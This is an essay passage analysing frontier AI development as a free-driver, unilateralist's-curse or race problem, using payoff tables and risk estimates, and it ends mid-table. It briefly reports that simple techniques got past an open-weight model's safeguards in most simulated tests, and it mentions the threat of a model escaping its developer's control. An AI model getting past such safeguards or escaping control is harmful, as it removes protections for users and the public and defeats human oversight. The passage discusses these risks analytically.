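Nobody appears to have called AI a free-driver problem in print. The closest match, Juvshik's *AI Has a ‘Free Rider’ Problem*, uses the opposite term. In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik pointed out that even if some companies stopped, others would have a financial interest in continuing. A company that continues may be free-riding on its rivals' caution, but it may also be a free driver, exposing everyone to a risk that most of them would refuse.

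Which description fits depends partly on what the company does. It can train a frontier model, one about as capable as any in existence, and keep it private. It can deploy the model as a service, letting customers use it over the internet while the weights stay on computers the company controls. Or it can publish the weights.

### Acting alone

Very few organisations can train a frontier model. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that only rich states with control over AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build the first one, which leaves the United States with its allies and perhaps China. Computing power is very unevenly spread even between those two. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre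 in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

An AI developer needs chip makers and data centres, much as a free driver in solar geoengineering would need an aircraft maker. Governments could order those suppliers to cut the developer off, so it can act alone only while those governments allow it. But it doesn't need permission from its rivals or from the other countries that would share the risk.

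A company with a trained model can deploy it or publish its weights without anyone's help. Publishing differs from solar geoengineering, though. Sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere cools the planet whatever anyone else does, but published weights have no effect until somebody runs them. The developer decides whether to make the capability available to everyone, but the effects then depend on what other people do with it.

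### What frontier AI costs after revenue

If a free driver had to be able to act cheaply in absolute terms, no frontier developer would qualify. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 2026 spending is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, more than twice what Wake Smith estimated it would cost to cool the planet by 1 °C.

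What matters to the actor, however, is what it expects to have left afterwards. Let C be what it spends, P any penalties that others impose, R the revenue it earns by going ahead, and B whatever else it gains. It goes ahead if

B + R > C + P.

For solar geoengineering, R is close to zero because nobody can charge the world for cooler weather. The operator therefore has to want the cooling enough to pay for it, and Weitzman had in mind a state that believed it was in danger. An AI company can go ahead for ordinary commercial reasons, because it expects R to exceed C even though C is enormous.

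So far this is mostly a hope. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but its net loss was $23.3 billion. The article attributes the loss largely to computing costs. That can't be right if computing cost about $10 billion, since revenue more than covered it. Accounting charges are a more likely explanation. The Chinese financial journalist 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* that changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments accounted for about $72 billion of the company's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year. Without them, Anthropic would have lost about $9 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

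Anthropic was still losing money in early 2026, and investors were covering the losses because they expected much higher revenue later. The company plans to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its revenue is running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic told investors that it needs significant revenue growth to meet these obligations and that long-term contracts do not cover much of its revenue.

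These commitments also make it expensive to stop. A government that decided against cooling the planet would save the cost of the flights, but a developer that decided its next model was too dangerous to sell would still owe money for computing. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, run for many years and are hard to cancel. On the other hand, if investors lost confidence and lenders asked for much higher yields, going ahead would look less profitable. Funds linked to Blackstone were planning to put $9 billion into debt for Anthropic's chips at a yield of more than 10%, which is high for such a fast-growing company.

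Developers earn nothing from a model until they deploy it. If a company expected governments to forbid the sale of a dangerous model, it would have little commercial reason to train one. A state might still pay to train one, either for military power or because it feared a rival would do so first.

Publishing a trained model's weights costs almost nothing, although the developer gives up some sales. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that by giving away its model Kimi K3, the Chinese developer Moonshot could spread it far beyond its own computers and compete better with American companies that keep their weights private.

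### How quickly a capability spreads

High costs limit who can train frontier models, but they don't keep any particular capability scarce for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. At that rate of 13-fold a year, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

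The price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new, starting at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the average rate that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Part of the fall may also come from investors covering developers' losses, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out.

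These are prices for using a model. A developer that runs its model as a service can still refuse a customer, but it can't refuse anyone who has downloaded the weights, so it matters how far open-weight models lag behind private ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available private model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since 2024, the lag at launch has mostly been two to six months. It would be longer if Raschka could count models that companies had built but not yet released.

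The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks, where the danger is clearest. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Earlier that year, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organisations use different tests, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has started to widen again.

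Large open-weight models still need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

A recent case shows how little a cautious developer can do about this. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a model with similarly strong abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards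 64% to 100% of the time. The analysis comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of a few months, but how widely the ability eventually spread depended on the developer most willing to publish.

### Who can opt out

Some of AI's harms are ordinary local externalities, which people can escape or get their own government to deal with. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how data centres raise electricity and water costs for people who live nearby. In Ohio, an electricity company told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The state's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even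 if they use less. This may not fully protect households, but Ohio can act without asking other states or countries.

A country can't prevent cross-border harms with its own rules. It can block a foreign AI service or forbid its citizens to run a published model, but criminals elsewhere can still use the model against them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox security fixes to work out how to attack people who had not yet received the update. This took about $1,000 of computing. Firefox has around 200 million users, and even those who have never used AI could be victims of such an attack.

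A country that bans an advanced AI model can end up worse off in one respect, because its citizens lose the model's benefits but remain exposed to much of the danger. If a misaligned system caused a global catastrophe, no country could opt out of the harm.

### How much risk is worth taking

To be a gob, advanced AI must do some good as well as harm. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of how people use open models. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis, even without a signal. A farmer who depends on such a tool might reasonably want better models sooner, while someone whose savings are exposed to better cyberattacks might want them later.

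A catastrophe is different, because it would be bad for everyone, including the developer that caused it. But a free-driver problem can still arise if developers disagree about how much risk to accept for the benefits.

Suppose four developers could each build the same new system, and the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept is 1%, 3%, 10% and 20% respectively. All four agree that the chance is 15%. The first three hold back but the fourth builds it, so everyone in the world faces that risk.

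Each developer's limit depends on how bad it considers a catastrophe compared with how good it considers success. Let G be what the developer thinks it gains if the system works, L what it thinks it loses in a catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe. The developer goes ahead when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the highest risk it will accept is G/(G + L). A limit of 20% means that it considers a catastrophe four times as bad as success is good, and a limit of 1% means 99 times as bad. If we set each developer's gain from success at 1, the expected value of going ahead at a 15% risk is 0.85 − 0.15L.

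| Highest risk the developer accepts | How bad a catastrophe is, compared with the gain from success | Expected value if anyone goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | −14 |
| 3% | 32 times | −4 |
| 10% | 9 times | −0.5 |
| 20% | 4 times | +0.25 |

The fourth developer expects to gain 0.25, and the other three expect to lose a total of 18.5. Adding these figures assumes that success is worth the same to all four and that all four benefit whoever builds the system. If the builder kept most of the benefit, the others would lose more.

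The highest limit in the group determines the outcome, as the highest preferred level of cooling does in Weitzman's model. Adding ten cautious developers would change nothing, but adding one that accepted a 30% risk would raise the limit for everyone. As the technology becomes cheaper and more actors can build a given system, the highest limit can rise but cannot fall. Safety work helps by lowering the risk. If the developers could cut it from 15% to 2%, three of the four would be willing to go ahead, and the one that was not would face a much smaller risk.

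Weitzman's voting theorem would not apply here, because it assumes that everyone agrees on how bad too much is compared with too little, and these developers disagree about that.

The example also leaves out everyone who doesn't run an AI company. In the climate case, each country at least has a government that could try to represent its people, but a developer's limit may reflect only its own interests. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people its system harms, so one that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than one that counts everybody's. The 20% limit in the example might come from this ordinary externality rather than from an unusually bold view of what is good for the world. And if the four companies' estimates of the risk had differed, an error could have led one of them to go ahead even if they all had the same limit.

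### A dial or a threshold

The countries in Weitzman's model can raise cooling by any amount, while the developers in the example face a single yes-or-no choice. Real AI development has some features of both.

AI capability increases gradually, as developers release a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, but it doesn't add up across developers as cooling does across countries. If two companies build equally good models, the frontier is no further ahead than if only one of them had. This makes capability closer to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, in which only the largest effort counts. The most eager developer still sets the level, but unlike a country that adds to its neighbours' cooling, it has to do most of the work itself, though it can learn from published research and weights.

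Danger could nevertheless arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up. They assume the leap, rather than argue that it will happen, in order to examine the case for racing. Accident risk might also jump if a small gain in capability carried a harmless model past the threshold at which it could escape its developer's control.

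One reckless developer is enough to cross a threshold, if there is one, but if the risk comes in small steps, the total can become large without anyone being reckless. Suppose developers release eight models in turn, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. A developer with a 3% limit would refuse to release a single system with a 15% risk, but it could approve all eight models if it judged each one separately.

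Small steps let developers learn from minor accidents before they cause a major one. This works only if the danger appears early and someone can undo the steps already taken.

### Who can undo it

With AI, it matters even more than with solar geoengineering to separate what the actor can undo from what others can.

A developer can stop a training run and delete the model. It can also withdraw a service, block customers who misuse it, or improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness. Withdrawing a service may get harder as hospitals and businesses come to rely on it, much as a long-running cooling programme becomes dangerous to stop. But customers can often switch to a rival's model, so losing the service should usually cause a smaller shock than ending the cooling.

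The government of the country where a company operates can order it to stop, but foreign governments can only pressure it or try to disrupt it. Katzke and Futerman think that a state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage. The state would have to attack before the system was finished. The prospect of an attack adds to P, the penalties that a developer expects, and might deter the developer, but an attack might also start a war.

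Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control how it is used. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring, which is why AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible". Releasing weights is therefore less reversible than the free driver's action in Weitzman's model, since his free driver can still stop.

A government could forbid the publication of model weights in advance. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not have bound Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Zhipu.

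People can still reduce the harm after a model is published. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, wrote that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that October, but he also thought that more people and money were going into repairing software. As with counter-geoengineering, the people at risk pay to offset someone else's choice. Repairing software has fewer drawbacks, since a repaired program stays safer and the model's useful applications continue. But defenders can repair software only if they find the weakness in time, and many other harms have no comparable remedy.

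Under Weitzman's voting rule, a quarter of the votes can bring the level of cooling back down after a mistake. But a later vote could not undo the harm if an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control away from people.

Publishing weights fits the free-driver conditions best, even though most of the harm depends on what other people do with the copies. Training and deployment fit less well, mainly because a developer's own government can stop them.

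| Condition | Training a frontier model | Deploying it as a service | Publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor suffices | Yes, for a few companies and states, while governments let suppliers sell to them | Yes, for any developer that has such a model and the computers to run it | Yes for the release, but misuse also needs somebody to run the model |
| Its net cost is small | Only if it expects to sell the model or wants it for other reasons | Yes, and it expects a profit, if revenue grows as planned | Yes, apart from lost sales |
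| Nobody can opt out | Not for local harms such as higher electricity bills, but yes if a misaligned system escapes | Countries can block the service, but not cross-border misuse or a global catastrophe | Yes for cross-border misuse and global catastrophe |
| Actors disagree on how much is best | Yes, about the risk worth taking | Yes, about the risk and who benefits | Yes, about whether open access is worth the misuse |
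| Others cannot easily undo it | The developer's government can halt it, and foreign governments have only pressure or force | The developer's government can order its withdrawal, but any permanent harm remains | Yes, since nobody can recall the copies, though defenders can reduce some harms |

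## What if developers agree on the goal but judge the risk differently?

In the earlier example, all four developers agreed that a new system had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the one that tolerated the most risk built it. Suppose instead that all four would accept a risk of up to 10%, but none of them knows that the true risk is 15%. They estimate it at 8%, 13%, 18% and 21%. The average of their estimates is exactly right, but the developer with the 8% estimate still builds the system.

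Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can start a project, harmful projects go ahead too often, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate can proceed even if the others decide against it. Solar geoengineering is one of their opening examples. Twenty technologically advanced nations each consider whether releasing sulphate particles would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and cools the planet by almost 1 °C.

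This differs from free-driving, despite the resemblance, because a free driver gets what it wants. The country that wanted 4 units of cooling in Weitzman's model made no mistake, and better climate science wouldn't have changed its mind. An actor under the unilateralist's curse fails by its own standards. The true risk of 15% is more than any of the four developers would accept, so the one that built the system made a bad bet for itself as well as for the other three, and would have stopped if it had known the risk.

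### The chance that somebody goes ahead

Let V be the true value of the project to everyone, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N actors sees only an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. An actor therefore holds back when d is no more than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less, the chance of holding back is F(−V). When the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

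P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is −1. A single actor then holds back with probability F(1), or about 84%.

| Actors able to start the project | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and the errors in the estimates average out to zero. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth when there are more estimates. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

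The clearest historical case that Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A case closer to publishing a model's weights came in the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. It is harder to say whether they were wrong than whether Austin was.

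The formula measures V against the typical size of an error, so the chance that somebody goes ahead depends on how bad the project is compared with how much people misjudge it. With five actors, that chance is 84% if V is −0.5, 11% if it is −2, and under 1% if it is −3. The curse therefore does little damage when a project is obviously terrible. But a terrible project could still have a V near zero on this scale if people's judgements of it were very unreliable.

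### How cautious to be

A well-meaning actor can allow for the curse without consulting the others. Suppose it knows that projects of this kind are as likely to be good as bad, and that their true values vary about as much as the errors in its estimates. A sole actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

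A lone actor that estimates the value at 1 should expect a true value of 0.5, because about half of such an estimate is usually error. With three other actors, its choice matters only if they all hold back, which would mean they all estimated the value below 1. Taking this into account lowers the expected value to zero, so the actor should be indifferent at an estimate of 1. If the true value, V, is −1, this threshold cuts the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

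*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse afflicts only those who take their own impressions at face value, though people often discuss it as if it afflicted everyone who acts alone. In its example, 15 researchers decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publication would do good. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. They can't solve this by all staying silent, because their silence would then reveal nothing about what they thought, and each would again have reason to trust their own judgement. The best each can do alone is to publish about 15% of the time when their impression is favourable. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would make either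 mistake less than 2% of the time.

People make some of this correction, but usually not enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants generally went ahead too often, acting on a small expected gain even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and this reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, but a company that expects a rival to release something similar next month may not feel solely responsible.

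### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer errs towards action. They can do this by sharing what they know, by correcting their own estimates as above, or by deferring to a group or one of its members. Someone who defers can still believe the group is wrong.

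The next table applies these methods to five actors with independent errors. A harmful project is assumed to have a value of −1 and a good one a value of 1.

| How the five decide | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above about 1.1 | 8% | 95% |
| One of them, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
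| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They share their estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of them can block the project | Almost 0% | 42% |

Even letting the tallest member decide, an example Bostrom and colleagues use, does much better than letting everyone act separately. Sharing estimates works best here, but it isn't always possible. The actors may not know who the others are, and the information itself may be dangerous, such as instructions for a cyberattack. People also keep disagreeing after seeing the same evidence, because they start from different assumptions. In theory, perfectly rational people who started from the same assumptions and knew one another's conclusions couldn't disagree.

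Voting raises the question of who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to carry out the project would exclude anyone who never developed the means because they judged it a bad idea. For example, a company that stayed out of frontier AI because it thought the risk too high would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include everyone the project would affect, or exclude an actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

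Groups have occasionally managed this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines in February 1975. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), also recommended building institutions that make such situations less likely, especially where the whole world is at stake.

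### How well the model fits AI developers

Few developers can train a frontier model, which keeps N small, but their number is growing, according to *AI in 2025* (2025), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Gleave (2025), who heads FAR.AI, pointed out in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that these developers are now spread across several countries, and that people are only as safe as the least safe model. As a capability gets cheaper, more developers can offer it. Later developers can at least see what happened to the first, but that comes too late if the first release has already done irreversible harm.

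Developers are also unlikely to err independently, because they read much of the same research, build similar systems and hire one another's staff. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,300 employees of the major Western AI companies had signed a joint statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. This suggests that views spread between companies, but it is only weak evidence of shared errors, since the signatories could be right.

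Shared errors weaken the curse. If half the variance in the five actors' errors comes from a mistake they all make, the chance that at least one of them starts a project with a value of −1 falls from 58% to 41%. With ten actors, it falls from 82% to 54%. If all the errors are identical, the chance is 16%, the same as with one actor.

But shared errors also weaken the remedies. If the five developers pool their estimates, the average for a harmful project is positive about 10% of the time with shared errors, instead of 1%. When every developer has overlooked the same danger, comparing estimates won't reveal it. People outside the industry, who may make different mistakes, can then contribute more than another developer could.

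People who start AI companies may also be unusually optimistic. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so people in the field probably underestimate how long human-level AI will take. That argument concerns speed rather than safety. *AI safety undervalues founders* is more relevant to judgments of risk. It argues, from impression rather than measurement, that the sceptical, risk-averse thinking that makes people worry about AI differs from the thinking that wins over investors and launches companies.

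Even a modest bias would have a large effect. If all five actors overestimated the project's value by half a standard deviation on average, the chance that at least one would go ahead with the harmful project would rise from 58% to 84%. The chance that a majority vote would approve it would rise from 3% to 17%.

### What insiders and outsiders think the risk is

Public estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty. Most of the individual figures below come from two Axios articles from September, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes from an interview a year earlier, reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts in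 May and June.

| Source of estimate | What it refers to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI catastrophe | Up to 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
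| Median expert on the panel, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | AI killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Median expert on the panel, if progress is slow | The same | 2% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | AI catastrophe | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

These estimates refer to different events, so comparing them exaggerates some disagreements and hides others. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports another survey, in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the panel's median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress.

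The differences are still too large for definitions to explain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of experts, began from the contrast between Yampolskiy and LeCun, whose estimate it describes as effectively zero. Hinton said that anyone giving such a probability, which would include Hinton, was "really just making a wild guess". The curse should be strong when judgements are this unreliable, because a harmful project can easily seem good to somebody.

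Part of the disagreement may resolve itself. The panel's median estimate is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, so people may disagree about the risk because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. They will know more about how fast it is improving by 2030. The panel's members also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one, which is much harder to find out safely.

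Amodei and Musk both started AI companies, yet their published risk estimates are well above what the median expert expects even with rapid progress. Their figures don't support the simplest explanation, that founders go ahead because they see less risk than others do. LeCun, whose estimate is lower, fits that explanation better. If the higher estimates are right, he is making the kind of mistake that causes the unilateralist's curse, but if he is right, there is little harm to prevent. Founders who admit to a high risk may still be too optimistic about the benefits, or about their own ability to build AI more safely than others.

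A developer can also estimate a high risk and still judge that building AI is good overall, because V includes the benefits. A developer that expected a 25% chance of catastrophe might go ahead if it considered a catastrophe less than three times as bad as success was good. It might also go ahead because it expected a competitor to build the system anyway. It wouldn't need to underestimate the danger in either case, so the curse can't explain why it builds.

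### When institutions already correct for it

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument for the curse but thought that society often manages the problem without anyone knowing about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Investors back many business ideas that most people consider worthless, and the economy benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong expected long international negotiations over geoengineering to bring out each country's information before anyone acted.

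In 2016, Armstrong expected the curse to matter most where such protections are missing: for disasters too rare to learn from, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies. He named future AI as an example of all three. Governments have since begun to intervene. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

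National rules only move the decision from developers to governments, as Bostrom and colleagues note. If each government decides for itself, the most optimistic one will allow what the others forbid. Publishing weights also removes the later stages that make Armstrong's drug example reassuring, because no trial takes place between release and use.

### Blocking a good project, and other objections

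The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can stop a project. If five actors each held a veto, they would approve a good project with a value of 1 only 42% of the time, even though each would judge it correctly 84% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example, though they say some presumably reflect national interests rather than honest errors. A treaty that let any member veto AI development would have the same weakness. Its members would almost never approve a harmful system, but they would also block many that could, for example, speed up medical research.

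One actor's initiative can sometimes help everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if a single state worked out how to align AI and shared the method, others would probably adopt it. Pessimists couldn't prevent this. Other developers might still reject a method that made their systems slower or more expensive, so Gleave wants safety researchers to produce techniques that give their users a competitive advantage.

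In the model, when V is positive, having more actors only makes it more likely that somebody goes ahead, as they should. People who think advanced AI is clearly worth building can therefore object that the curse is irrelevant to them. But the two sides disagree about whether V is positive, and the answer can differ from one decision to the next. AI as a whole could be very good for the world even if releasing a particular system six months too early was not.

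Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone could have done good on balance because other pressures to conform were so strong. Those pressures seem weaker in an industry where companies benefit from being first.

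The assumption of shared goals is harder to defend for AI. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the model to groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, explains that its remedies don't reliably work for actors with different goals. If ten organisations each have a 10% chance of misjudging a plan, the chance that none does is about 35%. Because all ten want to know if they are wrong, thorough internal and external criticism could cut each one's error rate to 3%, which would raise that chance to 74%.

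AI companies want that only to some extent. When Hubinger's warning spread in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. A company in that position may sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe and still have a strong financial incentive to believe that its next model is safe. It would then tend to err towards releasing the model, and more evidence would correct its errors only if someone else had a say in which tests to run and what counted as a failure.

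## Are AI developers free drivers, free riders or competitors in a race?

A developer that doubts whether its system is safe may still release it because it expects a competitor to release something similar. It may be sincere when it says it would stop if everyone else did, or it may intend to go ahead regardless and use the competitor as an excuse. It keeps building in both cases, so outsiders can't tell from its behaviour whether it would keep an agreement to stop.

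### Free-riding on other people's caution

In early accounts, everyone would benefit if all companies developed AI carefully, but each company has reasons to skimp on care. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that testing a system properly, studying its social effects and delaying its release all take time and money. Much of the harm from carelessness falls on people who aren't the company's customers. They thought drug companies have less of this problem because regulation, lawsuits and buyers make them pay more of the cost of unsafe products.

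Safety research is the clearest opportunity for free-riding. Suppose one piece of research costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of two developers, whichever of them does it.

| One developer's payoff | Its rival does the research | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It does the research | 1 | −1 |
| It does not | 2 | 0 |

Each developer is better off by 1 if it doesn't do the research, whatever its rival does. So neither does any, although both would gain if both did. As with emission cuts, the result is too little of something useful.

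The philosopher Juvshik extended the idea to pauses. Companies that paused would give the others a free ride, because the others could keep working and later share the benefits of safer AI. Likewise, if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue their own programmes.

The free-rider description fits only if one developer's pause makes everyone a little safer. It does when each risky release adds a little to the danger, because withholding any of them reduces the total. But if the danger comes from the first system to pass some threshold, and a competitor builds that system anyway, the pause protects nobody. The company that continues still gains from having one fewer competitor, which makes it a competitor in a race rather than a free rider.

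### Two questions that tell them apart

Suppose two developers can each stop or go ahead with a dangerous new system. If both stop, each gets 0. Finishing first is worth 6 and being left behind is worth −2, so if both go ahead with an even chance of winning, the race is worth 2 to each on average. If either goes ahead, both also suffer an expected harm H, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. The payoffs a developer expects therefore depend on its estimate of H.

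| Expected harm, H | Both stop | It goes ahead alone | Both go ahead | It stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free driver) | 0 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 (prisoner's dilemma) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| 8 (assurance game) | 0 | −2 | −6 | −10 |

When H is 1, the developer would build the system even if nobody else was competing. When H is 4, it is in a prisoner's dilemma: it would like everyone to stop, but if its rival stopped, it would take the chance to win. When H is 8, it is in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It wants to stop, and will do so if it is sure that its rival will too.

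Two questions therefore separate them.

| | Would it stop if its rivals verifiably had? | Would it rather everyone stopped than everyone went ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Free driver | No | No |
| Player in a prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |
| Player in an assurance game | Yes | Yes |

A developer could also answer yes to the first question and no to the second. For example, a small company that relies on research published by the leading developers might have to stop if they stopped, but would prefer that everyone continue.

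In every row of the payoff table, a developer whose rival is going ahead has a payoff 4 higher if it goes ahead too, so neither question covers that case.

### Why greater danger may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model on this last point. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all of the mental work that people do. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system does what its developer intended and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

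- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of success is 80%, and the winner takes everything, so that S is 0.

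| The system must be worth more than this | If a catastrophe costs each player 200 | If it costs each player 400 |
|---|---|---|
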